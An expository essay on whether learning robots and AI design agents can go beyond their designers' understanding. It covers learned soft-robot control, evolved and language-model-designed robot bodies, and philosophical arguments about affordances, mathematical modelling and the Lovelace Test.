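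A rubber finger can bend anywhere along its length, so an exact description of its shape would need infinitely many numbers. Rubber also takes time to settle after it stretches, and it weakens with use. Solving the equations for such materials is usually too slow for control, and the known shortcuts rely on assumptions about one kind of robot. Li and colleagues estimate that an expert needs about a month to model a soft robot, and the model still doesn't account for later changes in the material.

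Avoiding soft bodies rules out some useful designs. Robots that combine soft and rigid parts already do better than conventional ones at some jobs, such as working safely beside people, and a printer can make some of them in one piece. Habit also narrows the choice of bodies. In *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025) find it unsurprising that legged robots tend to resemble their engineers or their engineers' dogs.

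### Learning a body from video

Engineers describe how a robot responds to its motors with a Jacobian, a table of how far each part moves when each command changes slightly. For a rigid rod 20 centimetres long, simple geometry is enough: turning the joint by 0.01 radians moves the tip 2 millimetres. Li and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), trained a neural network to estimate the Jacobian from a picture of the robot:

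δx = J(x, I) δu

Here x is a point on the robot, I is the camera image, δu is a small change in the commands and δx is the resulting movement of the point. Suppose air pressure drives a soft hand. In its current position, one more unit of pressure in chamber A moves the fingertip 2 millimetres left, and one more unit in chamber B moves it 1 millimetre up. To move the fingertip 4 millimetres left and 3 up, the controller adds 2 units to A and 3 to B. These figures change as the hand bends, so the network has to estimate them from the image.

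To collect training data, people first mark which commands are safe. The robot then carries out random safe commands for two or three hours in front of 12 cameras that also measure depth. At each training step, the network receives an image from one camera and predicts the robot's shape and the Jacobian at every point. A program then calculates how the robot's motion should look from a second camera's position and compares this with what that camera recorded. The difference determines how the network's weights change. Nobody labels the robot's parts or tells the network which motor drives which finger.

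After training, the controller needs only one ordinary camera to control the robot. A person steers the robot through a task once, and a program tracks how points on the robot's surface move in the video. About 12 times a second, the controller searches for the command that should move those points towards their next positions.

The researchers tried the method on four robots. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying 3D Representation and Control of Diverse Robots with a Single Camera*, an earlier version of the paper, give their prices:

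| Robot | Price | Task | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegro hand (rigid, 16 joints) | Over $15,000 | Opening and closing the fingers | Under 3° per joint, under 4 mm per fingertip |
| Poppy arm (printed parts, loose joints) | $270 | Drawing a square in the air | Under 6 mm on average |
| Soft platform that moves like a wrist | About $1,200 | Turning to a target with 350 g of weights attached | 7.3 mm |

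The fourth robot was a $300 air-driven hand, printed in one piece from soft and rigid material. On the end of an industrial arm, it took a tool out of a glass and pushed an apple with it. The network estimated distance least accurately for this hand, with an average error of 6.5 millimetres, possibly because the hand's air tubes are translucent. It predicted movement least accurately for the Poppy arm, whose cheap joints are slightly loose. The arm still drew accurately because the controller kept tracking its position through the camera. The soft platform also worked with its weights on without retraining, although they made it tilt visibly.

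On the Allegro hand, which engineers can describe accurately, the network's predicted directions of movement differed from those of an expert's model by 7° on average. The method is therefore most useful for bodies without a good model. For example, the hand-made model that the researchers used for comparison on the soft platform left out twisting.

The network learned facts about each body that nobody had given it, but the researchers built in two general facts, that the effects of small commands add up and that neighbouring points on a robot tend to move together. A network without this structure performed much worse on unfamiliar commands. As with the convolutional networks that Brooks discussed, people had to know something beforehand, but this knowledge applies to almost any machine and is far less than they would need to write the equations for a particular soft hand.

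According to MIT EECS's *Robot, know thyself*, designers of soft robots often add sensors or stiffen parts to make the robots possible to model, and the new method makes this unnecessary. All four test robots were existing designs, so the tests don't show what designers would build with this freedom. The method also has to be trained again for each new robot, and it assumes the robot moves slowly enough for its body to settle after each command. It works only if the camera can see everything needed to control the robot, and a camera watching a walking robot may not be able to tell whether a foot is touching the ground.

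### Searching for a body

If a network can learn to control a body that nobody can model, people no longer need to understand a body before building it. They still have to think of it, unless a program can do that too. *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure as one search inside another:

x* = argmax f(x, c*(x)), where c*(x) = argmax f(x, c)

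Here x is a body, c is a controller and f is the score they achieve together. The outer search proposes bodies. For each one, the inner search trains a controller, usually by reinforcement learning, and returns the score. Skipping the inner search would put new bodies at a disadvantage. *Evolving Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that changing the body also changes the layout of sensors and motors, so the old controller may no longer fit, and that retraining takes a lot of computation.

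This procedure might find bodies that people miss. *Identifying and Exploiting Structure in Robot Co-Design* examined four tasks and found that, among the better designs, quality depended on changing the body and the controller together. For example, longer legs may help a robot only if it also takes slower steps. An engineer who tested each change alone would see the robot get worse both times and might reject both.

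*Evolving Embodied Intelligence* traces the approach to Karl Sims's 1994 virtual creatures, whose jointed bodies and neural networks evolved together. Later in the 1990s, Pablo Funes and Jordan Pollack evolved Lego structures in simulation and built them from real bricks. In 2000, Hod Lipson and Pollack printed robots made of evolved bars and actuators. A more recent program designs a walking robot in seconds on a cheap computer. According to the University of Vermont, it finds and corrects the flaws in each attempt, such as a leg that is too long. Its robots could walk across a table but could not sense their own bodies.

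Yu and colleagues wanted machine-designed robots that could run outdoors. Their building block is a leg about half a metre long, made of two rods joined by a sphere that contains a motor, a battery and a computer. One leg can roll, turn and jump by itself. Two legs can bolt together in 435 ways, and five in roughly 100 billion. The team trained a network to summarize each design in eight numbers, which gave a search program a much smaller space to explore. For every design the program tried, the team used reinforcement learning to train a new controller in simulation.

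The team built three of the designs it found, with three, four and five legs. The three-legged one heaves itself forward like a seal. The controllers were trained only in simulation, on flat ground with random changes to friction, mass and other properties. The robots still crossed gravel, mud, sand, grass and tree roots without further training. Sam Kriegman, who led the work, says in Northwestern University's *These robots are born to run — and never die* (2026) that evolution can produce designs "beyond what humans were previously capable of imagining".

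The robots' strange bodies are not necessarily better than conventional ones. Yu and colleagues also designed a four-legged robot by hand from five of the same modules, using one as a flexible spine, and it crossed the same kinds of ground. They concede that the most agile conventional robots may outmanoeuvre theirs. People had also designed the module itself, including the joint angle that lets it jump and roll, so the search chose only how to bolt the modules together.

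### Language models as robot engineers

*RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, November 2026) gave language models a much freer task. Four models, working as agents that could write and run programs, could use 132 kinds of parts, including bricks, gears, chains, wheels and motors. They had to design a small robot and a timed list of motor commands that would carry it over an obstacle. The ten obstacles, which included a wall, a gap, a seesaw and a rope, each had three levels of difficulty. An agent had 30 simulations to find a design that worked. If it failed, it got 30 more and could add up to four copies of a 3D-printed part it designed itself.

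Nehme and colleagues estimate that 25 pieces from this inventory could form about 10⁶⁸ different assemblies. Random search and an evolutionary algorithm, each with 30 simulations per task, found nothing that worked. With 300 simulations, they succeeded in three of 20 attempts at the easiest level, while the agents passed 98% of the tasks at that level.

The agents' advantage came partly from what they already knew about engineering, but that knowledge was not enough on its own. When models had to give a design in a single answer, without the simulator, the best one passed two of the 30 tasks.

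The researchers then built every design that had passed a task in simulation and ran it on a real course, with up to three tries:

| Level | Tasks attempted by the four agents | Passed in simulation | Crossed the real course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 39 | 30 |
| 2 | 40 | 28 | 19 |
| 3 | 40 | 19 | 8 |

About two thirds of the designs that succeeded in simulation also succeeded in reality. The researchers' first simulator had used public data about the parts, and none of the 15 designs that passed in it could cross the real course. Tyres slipped, joints pulled apart and gears slid out of contact.

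One of the agents, Claude Opus 5.5, then took over correcting the simulator. It asked the researchers for measurements, such as how much twisting force a friction pin can hold. The measured value was 4.5 newton-millimetres, less than a fifth of the 24.5 used in the simulator. The agent also compared films of the robots with their simulations and added missing effects, such as chains that skip teeth under load. The corrected simulator gave the right result for 35 of the 38 real runs used to develop and check it.

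The researchers had not known the strength of the pin, and the later designs had to allow for it. This is a small, familiar kind of step past the knowledge limit, because the simulator already had a parameter for pin strength. The effects missing from the simulator are more interesting, although anyone watching a chain skip could have identified that one. In both cases the new information came from real parts, as Ashby would have expected, and people took the measurements and built the robots.

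Real failures also led to better designs. When a robot failed at the first two levels, its agent received the film and could change both the robot and its own copy of the simulator. Opus 5.5 saw its robot's spoked wheels spinning against a ridge. It lowered the friction of hard plastic in the simulator from 0.39 to 0.30, which made the simulated robot fail in the same way, and then designed a robot that crossed the ridge. One round of such changes cut the number of failures from 18 to 5. The agents had just seen their robots fail on the same course, so this doesn't show that they would do better on a new one.

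The agents struggled to combine their successes in one robot. Nehme and colleagues asked each agent to design a single robot that could cross all ten obstacles at the easiest level, and the best robot crossed six. A robot needs high ground clearance for the bumps and a narrow body for the narrow bridge, while a light body that can hang works better on the rope. When separate agents each specialized in one obstacle and another agent combined their designs, the best robot crossed seven in simulation.

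### Sticking with the first idea

Nehme and colleagues also examined what the agents changed between one simulation and the next. Only 4% of these steps changed the concept, which the researchers defined as replacing at least a third of the parts and clearly altering the robot's appearance. Most of the others adjusted the same machine or just its motor commands. Agents that never passed a task made much the same kinds of changes, and typically ran 33 simulations in a row without improvement.

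In a separate analysis, the researchers grouped similar designs into families and measured how much each step improved on the best result so far. On average, steps into a new family improved it about 3.8 times as much as steps within the same family. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 5.8, but other ways of grouping the designs also gave ratios above three.

It would be natural to conclude that the agents should have tried more ideas, but the comparison between them doesn't support this:

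| Agent | Tasks passed in simulation | Runs that passed with the first idea | New ideas that beat the best design so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 57% | 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 77% | 40% | 13% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 77% | 53% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 53% | 25% | 15% |

Sonnet 5.5 tried the most ideas before succeeding and passed the fewest tasks. Opus 5.5 often started with a workable idea, and when it switched, its new idea was much more likely to help. Nehme and colleagues attribute the difference to engineering knowledge the models had before the task began. These figures suggest that the quality of an agent's ideas matters more than their number. They can't show that exploration is harmful, because an agent that passes early has no reason to explore further.

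The agents switched mechanisms more readily after a real robot failed. When a robot got partway across before failing, they usually replaced the failed mechanism, and all seven robots they rebuilt this way succeeded. The sample is small, but seeing a real robot get stuck may be a better reason to abandon an idea than another poor score in a simulator.

### Turning a search into written rules

An ordinary evolutionary search keeps its best bodies and discards most of the lessons it could have drawn from the failures. *When Search Becomes Memory* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) introduces Auto-Robotist, which has a language model write those lessons down. The robots are two-dimensional and exist only in simulation. Each is a grid of squares, and each square is empty, rigid, soft or one of two kinds of muscle. A 5 by 5 grid allows 5²⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, arrangements, though not all of them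 are valid robots. Testing one body means training a controller for it over 512,000 time steps.

Each round tests 25 new bodies. The language model proposes 15 of them by editing good earlier bodies, guided by the written rules, and random mutation produces the other 10. The model then compares successful bodies with unsuccessful ones. It can name a new type of structure, add or revise rules about an existing type, or merge two types that turn out to be the same. One type is the "portal frame", an arch that carries weight around the muscles. A typical rule is to support a central column of muscle with a rigid frame at the side. The rules describe relations between parts rather than the coordinates of squares, so they can also apply to a larger grid.

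The program uses each type of structure according to how well it has worked:

w = (1 + Σ min(max(gᵢ/2, 0), 1)) / (2 + n)

Here n is the number of bodies of that type tested so far, and gᵢ is the improvement of the i-th body over the one it came from. A new type starts with a weight of 1/2. If its first four bodies each gain at least 2 points, the weight rises to 5/6. If all four gain nothing, it falls to 1/6. The program chooses types at random in proportion to their weights, so it still occasionally tries unsuccessful ones.

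On 5 by 5 grids, Auto-Robotist had a higher average score than a standard evolutionary algorithm on all seven tasks, and it reached the algorithm's final score 1.66 times as fast on average. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 9.55 versus 9.54 on walking, but on carrying an object Auto-Robotist scored 8.19 versus 6.40.

Wang and colleagues then applied the rules to 10 by 10 grids, where the number of possible bodies exceeds 10⁶⁹. They also gave Auto-Robotist a good 5 by 5 body as an example. Auto-Robotist beat the evolutionary algorithm on six tasks and tied on the seventh, with an average gain of 1.45 points. The carrying task accounts for more than half of that gain. Auto-Robotist scored 7.22 on it, while the evolutionary algorithm scored 1.38, much worse than it had on the small grid. Without carrying, the average gain is about 0.71.

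When given the rules without the example body, Auto-Robotist beat the evolutionary algorithm on walking, carrying and jumping, and did slightly worse on the other four tasks. The rules therefore held some knowledge that transferred, but for several tasks the program also needed an example body to start from.

Random mutation also helped Auto-Robotist. On an object-pushing task, its score fell by 24% when the language model proposed all 25 bodies and none came from mutation. The score fell by about as much when the model was no longer given the detailed rules and the evidence for them. A language model's bias toward certain kinds of robot may exclude some good bodies, much as the rules of Ashby's mediocre chess player would exclude some good moves.

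### Invention or recombination?

Both systems rely heavily on human engineering. The rules that Auto-Robotist writes concern frames, arches, bridges and braced spines, partly because its instructions tell the model to use such words. A structural engineer would find most of these ideas familiar. The program adds evidence about which of them work for a particular muscle-driven body, in a form that people can read and check.

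RoboBuilder's agents produced cable cars, walkers, large printed hoops that roll, and "whegs", which are wheels with legs in place of a rim. Nehme and colleagues describe these as inventions. By their measure, the agents' designs were very different from those of the computer searches, but the searches produced only vehicles with wheels or treads. The agents' designs look less original when compared with human engineering, because cable cars are older than robots and Yu and colleagues mention whegs as an established class of robot.

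Different agents also tended to design similar machines for the same obstacle. For each design, the researchers found the 50 most similar designs by other agents, and 47% of these were for the same obstacle, compared with the 10% expected by chance. They conclude that the obstacle determines the design. The designs may also be similar because all four models learned engineering from much the same human writing. Testing a system that had learned no engineering from people could separate the two explanations, but the searches of this kind hardly ever succeeded.

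Recombining known ideas could produce robots that people would not have designed. Whegs themselves came from combining wheels and legs. Testing this would require giving human engineers the same parts, rules and number of simulations, but RoboBuilder compares its agents only with computer searches and with one another. The search for gravitational-wave detectors had a stronger benchmark because it had to beat layouts that specialists had already drawn up. The agents' robots also use more pieces than they need. The typical successful design had 114, which is 2.6 times as many as the successful design with the fewest pieces for the same task.

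Choices people made in advance also limited how original a RoboBuilder robot could be. The printed part could have any shape that fitted the printer, but every other part had to come from the inventory. The rules banned sensors, so the robots ran open-loop and no agent could design a body that used touch to get over an obstacle.

The researchers also built robots for single obstacles only if they had passed in simulation. A body that relied on some effect missing from the simulator, as Thompson's circuit did, would have failed in simulation and never been built. The exception was the robots meant for all ten obstacles, which the researchers ran on every real course. Two of the four each crossed one more obstacle than they had in simulation. Both extra crossings were borderline cases that also succeeded in simulation under slightly different conditions, so they aren't evidence of an effect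 missing from the simulator.

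## Is there a limit in principle that no learning robot can pass?

Most limits on robots so far came from choices that people could have made differently, such as a parts list without sensors or a simulator without mud. Some philosophers and scientists argue that one limit would remain whatever the designers chose. One argument concerns the uses of objects, and another what engineers can describe mathematically. Both are mainly about artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, but their premises also apply to robots.

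### The engine block and the coconut

An affordance is a use that an object or situation offers to a particular agent. A staircase affords climbing to an adult but not to a newborn baby. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, take a car's engine block as their example. Its makers meant it to propel a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight or a wine rack, with bottles in its cylinder bores. Someone could even crack a coconut on one of its corners. Their argument runs as follows:

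1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, because they depend on the goals, abilities and circumstances of whoever uses it, and these keep changing.
2. In general, nobody can deduce one use from another. The fact that an engine block holds down paper does not imply that it cracks coconuts.
3. An algorithm works by deduction within an ontology, a set of things, properties and relations that people supplied, explicitly or implicitly. It can combine these in new ways but cannot go beyond them.
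4. A robot's control program is an algorithm, even if it learns.
5. A robot therefore cannot discover a truly new use for an object. Living things can, so no algorithm can do everything that they do.

Roli and colleagues allow that a program could deduce the coconut trick from three facts: the block has hard, sharp corners, breakable things break when hit against such corners, and coconuts are breakable. But they wouldn't count this as a discovery, because people had already put the answer in. They compare a program to LEGO bricks, which can be combined in a huge number of ways, but only with joints that the manufacturer designed. Someone with sticky tape and a cutter can make joints and shapes that nobody could have listed.

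Roli and colleagues argue that a robot doesn't escape its program's ontology by moving around and sensing the real world. They imagine a robot that has to open a coconut using only an engine block. By moving at random, it may hit the block and register that the block is hard and sharp. It may also push the block to the left. The robot has no way to know that the hardness will be useful and the movement to the left will not. If the solution takes several steps, the robot has no sign of progress until the nut cracks, so it can't improve gradually. They conclude that reaching the goal is "blind luck over some unknown time scale".

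Roli and colleagues apply the same reasoning to simulated evolution. In a program called Avida, digital organisms compete for resources and reproduce, and some evolve into parasites. Roli and colleagues argue that these organisms can exploit a new food source only because the programmers defined it as food. This resembles Bird and Layzell's argument about simulated senses, but Roli and colleagues go further and hold that only living agents can keep evolution producing new kinds of opportunity.

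### Can a search find a use that nobody listed?

The first premise is plausible, but a robot may still find a use that nobody can list in advance, because it can search through movements instead of uses. Suppose a robot has 12 motors, each receiving 50 commands a second, and each command has 256 possible values. The robot can then make 256⁶⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁴⁵, different one-second movements. Engineers can define this whole set without thinking of any uses. If the robot can crack a coconut on an engine block within a second, the set contains a movement that does it. The set also contains movements that use the block in ways nobody has thought of.

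As Ashby argued, producing the possibilities is the easy part. Suppose that opening the coconut takes four actions in the right order, and the robot has 100 actions to choose from at each step. There are 100⁴ = 100 million sequences, and trying them all at ten seconds each would take about 32 years. If the robot could tell after each action whether it had chosen correctly, it would need at most 400 attempts, or a little over an hour. A robot often has no such guidance, as Roli and colleagues say, but this makes discovery slow rather than impossible. A simulator that computed a million actions per second would try all the sequences in under seven minutes.

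The simulator would need equations for how hard objects collide and how shells break, but not a rule about opening coconuts with engine blocks. Roli and colleagues can answer that their third premise covers whatever an ontology contains implicitly. They say that even when a chess program's moves surprise people, those moves follow from its rules by "simple combinatorics". By this reasoning, the simulator already contained the coconut trick implicitly.

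The word "predefined" is ambiguous in the same way as Samuel's phrase "put in". If everything that follows from the laws of mechanics counts as predefined, a robot may still discover any use that depends only on mechanics, including uses its designers never imagined, so the argument does not limit robots to what their designers understand. If only the uses that people foresaw count as predefined, the third premise is false, because the simulated hide-and-seek players rode on boxes, a use that nobody had foreseen.

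The premise is even weaker for trials on real hardware, because nobody writes the physical laws that determine how a real coconut breaks. The evolved radio is a possible counterexample, since nothing in the search program represented aerials.

Roli and colleagues compare their conclusion to Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. They say that some behaviour of an organism will always fall outside any given model, but that people can always extend the model to include it. It follows that every list of uses leaves something out, but not that some particular use is missing from every list, just as every whole number has a larger one but no whole number is larger than all the rest. A robot that keeps learning can add to its first list.

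Animals face the same difficulty as the robot. Roli and colleagues mention New Caledonian crows, which solve problems that take several steps. A crow may get no food until the last step, so it needs a way to choose the earlier ones. Roli and colleagues say that organisms have goals that matter to them and can therefore make meaning out of what they find. But a hungry castaway wants the coconut open just as much before noticing the block's corner as after, so wanting it cannot be the whole explanation. Roli and colleagues also compare insight to finding the light switch in a dark room, which describes the experience but doesn't explain how anyone finds the switch.

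Other researchers explain affordances in terms of computation. According to *Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality* (2025), an object's possible uses exist whether or not anyone perceives them. An agent infers some of them from its limited sensory input and chooses the action with the highest predicted value and confidence. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) treats affordances as parts of a model that predicts the results of the agent's possible actions, including opportunities those actions would create.

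On these accounts, a robot needs a good way to predict what its actions will do, and nobody has to give it a list of uses. The legged robot that chose its commands by predicting their results already worked somewhat like this, though only for its own movement. A robot that could also predict what happens to coconuts would have a much better chance than one moving at random.

### What Jaeger thinks machines lack

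Johannes Jaeger, one of the three authors of the engine-block argument, has since developed the comparison between organisms and machines. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes three differences:

- Organisms make themselves. A cell's enzymes help build its membrane, which maintains the conditions in which proteins can fold into working enzymes. Because a cell has to work to stay alive, some things are good or bad for it. An algorithm has no such stake in anything, and its goals come from people.
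- A cell has no separate hardware and software. Its genes code for the enzymes that read the genes. Engineers design computers to keep the two apart, so that one machine can run many programs.
- Organisms live in a "large world", in which information is scarce or misleading and most problems have no clear definition. Algorithms live in a "small world", in which people have already defined the variables and the goal.

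Jaeger does not think that a robot's body removes these differences, because people still have to supply the interface between its software and its surroundings. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) goes further and argues that a robot is as sealed off from the world as the man in philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. However, the paper is about whether computation can produce experience. A robot that experienced nothing could still crack a coconut, so the conclusion has no direct bearing on how well robots perform or what facts they can use.

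The third difference is more directly about learning. Before an organism can solve a problem, it has to pick out the few features of its surroundings that matter. Jaeger argues that an algorithm cannot do this in general, because someone would first have to define what it searches through, and that already requires a judgement about relevance.

For a robot, that first judgement can be very broad. The designers can supply all the pixels from a camera and use training to find which patterns help, so they don't have to know what distinguishes a ripe coconut from an unripe one. They do have to include a camera, so Jaeger's argument partly holds as a version of the sensing limit. But an individual animal can't learn from what it can't sense either.

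Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, offer an account of how organisms find out what matters. In their account, an organism sets competing strategies against one another, repeatedly checks its progress and sometimes switches strategies. They call this "a Darwinian adaptive evolutionary dynamic", which sounds much like an evolutionary algorithm. But they argue that no algorithm could fully capture it, because an organism's goals, actions and opportunities continually create one another. In an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, people fix the scoring rule and the possible variations before the search begins.

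Jaeger (2026) makes the case more formally in *The Cyborg Myth*, a February talk in Vienna. The talk defines a machine as a physical system whose functions a universal Turing machine, an idealized general-purpose computer, could simulate perfectly. A cell's parts exist only because they produce one another, and Jaeger argues that this circularity makes it impossible to define all the cell's possible states in advance. People can simulate some of what a cell does, but never everything it might do. A robot's software, by contrast, cannot rebuild the hardware it runs on, even when many computers are connected.

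Thompson's tone circuit doesn't fit neatly into this division. It relied on physical effects in the chip, so its "software" was not independent of its hardware, and it arguably wasn't running an algorithm at all. In 2023, Jaeger listed chips of this type among the best configurable hardware available, but stressed that they fall far short of hardware that a program generates for its own purposes. A robot controlled by an evolved circuit might be an exception to the premise that robots run algorithms, but a person would still have chosen its goal.

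Jaeger's position also allows for future machines of a different kind. In Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), a podcast interview from July, the host asked whether people could ever build a device with judgement like a living thing's. Jaeger agreed that they could, but said it would need a radically different design and would not come soon. The 2022 paper likewise limits its conclusion to "the current algorithmic frame" and suggests that robots made from living cells might escape it. So even supporters of the affordance argument do not present it as a limit on every possible robot.

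In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) draw on the same tradition in biology but reject an all-or-nothing view of agency. They distinguish between maintaining oneself, pursuing goals, adjusting one's behaviour to possible futures, and rebuilding one's means of sensing, acting and judging success. They want experiments to determine which of these a given system does. They treat whether a system's purposes come from within as one test among several, and doubt that it alone separates every organism from every possible machine. By this approach, Pask's dish of growing metal threads would deserve some credit for rebuilding how it sensed, though a person still judged its success.

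Most robots clearly lack goals of their own in Jaeger's sense. This matters a great deal for whether they are agents, but less for whether they can exceed their designers' understanding, because a designer can want a coconut opened without knowing how to open it.

### Improvised feet and printed parts

The engine-block robot is imaginary, but real experiments have tested parts of the problem. In one, Liu and colleagues' robot lost its lower legs and found a way to walk on its thighs, a use that nobody had listed for them.

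Roli and colleagues could say that the robot merely varied movements it had practised in simulation to reach a goal its designers had set. Their opponents could reply that an animal also varies what it has practised when it improvises. The robot did find a working use for a damaged part within seconds, without anyone defining that use.

The RoboBuilder experiment is closer to tool use, because language models had to get a robot over obstacles with whatever they could make from a stock of parts. It also resembles Roli and colleagues' LEGO comparison. Most of the parts joined only in ways their manufacturer intended, but the printer let the agents make new shapes, such as the large rolling hoops, roughly as the cutter lets the person do in that comparison.

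This is still weak evidence against the affordance argument. An agent that built a cable car from parts may have been recalling a use for them that people discovered long ago. But the experiment's designers did not specify the hoops or the cable cars, so the results count against the stronger claim that people must foresee each use a machine finds.

A more decisive experiment would give a robot a goal and an object unlike any in its training, with no language model to suggest familiar uses. The designers would first list every use they could think of, and the researchers would then see whether the robot found another that worked. The researchers and the sceptics would also have to agree in advance which uses the robot's program already contained implicitly. Otherwise, the sceptics could say after any success that the program had contained that use from the start.

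Roli and colleagues consider a related objection, that experiments may not be able to distinguish real agency from a sophisticated imitation. They call it "quite serious" and accept that their argument might then have no practical importance. They answer that their account explains more about living things, such as how they maintain and repair themselves. That may be a good reason to prefer their account as a theory of life. But if an algorithm could imitate everything an organism does with a tool, the account would set no limit on what robots can do with tools.

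### Must engineers be able to model what they build?

Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue for a limit on mathematical grounds. The book is a second edition, and its core argument is the same as in the first:

1. Human intelligence is a capability of the brain and nervous system, which form a complex system.
2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would let it operate inside a computer.
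3. Engineers can build a machine to meet given requirements only if they have a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Engineers therefore cannot build a machine with human-level intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a demanding sense. Jonathan Simon's reply to the first edition, *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024), lists seven features they attribute to complex systems. For example, the parts of a complex system can come and go or change function, the system draws energy from outside, and small differences at the start can lead to large ones later. Living things have all seven features. Landgrebe and Smith call a computer a logic system, meaning one whose behaviour people can predict from physics and logic. They put learned systems in the same category. In their view, training a large language model produces a very long equation with billions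 of adjustable numbers, which is no more a complex system than any other program.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that the second premise mixes the claim that no known mathematics can model complex systems with the stronger claim that no such mathematics could exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the stronger claim, but Rapaport thinks their evidence supports only the weaker one. Landgrebe and Smith compare their result to Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists, but Landgrebe and Smith give no comparable proof. They rely partly on the opinions of eminent physicists, and many of their claims concern "existing" or "known" mathematics.

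Rapaport also questions whether a machine needs such an accurate model. A balloonist doesn't have to calculate the motion of every atom in the balloon, and a self-driving car could be useful without being perfectly safe. People act on incomplete models of the world too. He suggests that incompleteness may even be necessary, because someone who tried to take everything into account would be too overwhelmed to act.

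Landgrebe and Smith have replied that their argument does not depend on perfection. They say that people cannot model even the system that lets a parrot cope with a new situation, and that approximations don't help, because human mathematics can describe only regularities and complex systems are irregular. The limit therefore depends on human mathematical ability, so it applies to robots only if people need a mathematical model of whatever they build.

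The book, as quoted by Rapaport, objects that the results of approximations "will deviate exponentially from reality". This can make a long weather forecast useless, because the forecaster can't change the weather to match it. But a robot can correct its own movements. Suppose an error of 1 millimetre in a robot's position doubles every second. After ten seconds, it is more than a metre. If the robot uses a sensor to reduce the error to 1 millimetre ten times a second, the error never exceeds about 1.07 millimetres. Feedback won't work if the sensor provides too little information or the robot can't respond in time, but these are limits of a particular robot.

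Jonathan Simon makes a broader version of this point about coping with a complex world. If coping means doing as well as someone with an accurate model of everything relevant, people don't cope either. If it means something less demanding, a computer may not need accurate models to cope. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the argument he attacks is flawed, but deny making it.

Simon also rejects the idea that a computer, as a logic system, can only model other logic systems. His example is the Game of Life, a grid whose squares switch on and off according to a few simple rules. People can know all the rules and still have to run the program to see what happens. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such a program only imitates some of a complex system's output. But the right output would be enough for a robot that has to cross a muddy field.

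The third premise, that building requires a model, has the clearest counterexamples. People bred sheepdogs long before anyone had a mathematical model of any part of a dog. Rapaport notes that Landgrebe and Smith count steam engines among the systems that people cannot fully analyse, yet engineers build them. He also quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Landgrebe and Smith concede that tests of a machine need not be mathematical, since nobody has a mathematical model of how friction slows a car's tyres.

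Selection lets people build something by testing it, even if they cannot predict how it will behave. Landgrebe and Smith reject the idea of an evolving machine because, they say, engineers always design a machine from a model that fixes its possible states. In Thompson's experiment, the chip's configuration bits did fix which circuits the search could try. But he had no model that predicted what each circuit would do on the chip, and he still obtained one that met his requirement.

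A defender could say that telling two tones apart is far from human intelligence, and that selection might never get that far. That is a reasonable doubt about how much a search can achieve in the time available, but it is no longer an argument that engineers must be able to model what they build.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would not rule out robots that outperform people. Landgrebe and Smith accept that AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go, plays it better than any human. They deny that it is intelligent, because they define intelligence as responding appropriately to a new situation without trial and error. By that definition, the six-legged robot that needed about eight trials to find a new gait after damage was not intelligent. It could still walk on its remaining legs in a way that nobody had designed.

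## Can people come to understand a controller that they did not design?

After losing a leg, the six-legged robot found a gait that nobody had designed, but the robot's designers could partly explain it afterwards. A neural network is usually much harder to explain than the movement it produces. Its designers know how they trained it but may need years to find out how it works, if they ever do.

### The Lovelace Test

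Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, proposed judging a machine by whether its designer can account for what it produces. They named the test after Ada Lovelace because she had denied that Babbage's engine could originate anything. Bringsjord, in *Is It Possible to Build Dramatically Compelling Interactive Digital Entertainment*, sets out the conditions. A machine passes if:

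1. It produces some output, such as a story or a proof.
2. The output comes from a process that the machine can repeat, not from a hardware fault.
3. Its designer, or someone with the same knowledge and resources, cannot explain the output by referring to the machine's architecture, stored knowledge and core functions.

The designer may freeze the machine, inspect its parts and take up to about two years over the explanation.

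Bringsjord's examples show that he requires little of an explanation. OTTER, a theorem-proving program, would fail the test even if it settled a question that had defeated mathematicians for decades, because its designer could account for the proof by pointing to the encoded problem, the search algorithm and the rules of inference. BRUTUS, a story-writing program that Bringsjord and Ferrucci built, also fails. When it compares a character's eyes to bleeding suns, it is filling in a template with a word from a list of bizarre modifiers, and both the template and the list are Ferrucci's work.

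By this standard, a neural network would fail too. Bringsjord says that designers can imagine producing a program's output themselves by following its code, and they can imagine doing the same with a network. The network that Kunapuli and colleagues tested on a drone had three layers of 256 units, so working out a single command by hand would take at least 131,000 multiplications. At ten seconds each, these would take about 15 days without a break, well within the two years. But the designer still might not know why the drone turned left, even after following every step from the sensor readings to the motors.

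*The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) mentions the criticism that no machine could pass the original Lovelace Test, since anyone able to build the machine could explain its output given enough time. This supposedly applies even to learning systems, because the designer can deduce what data would lead to the output. But knowing the data only explains how the controller came about. The team that trained ANYmal D knows its reward and training tasks completely. If the robot began to stumble on wet stairs, they would know how to retrain it, but not necessarily which weights were responsible.

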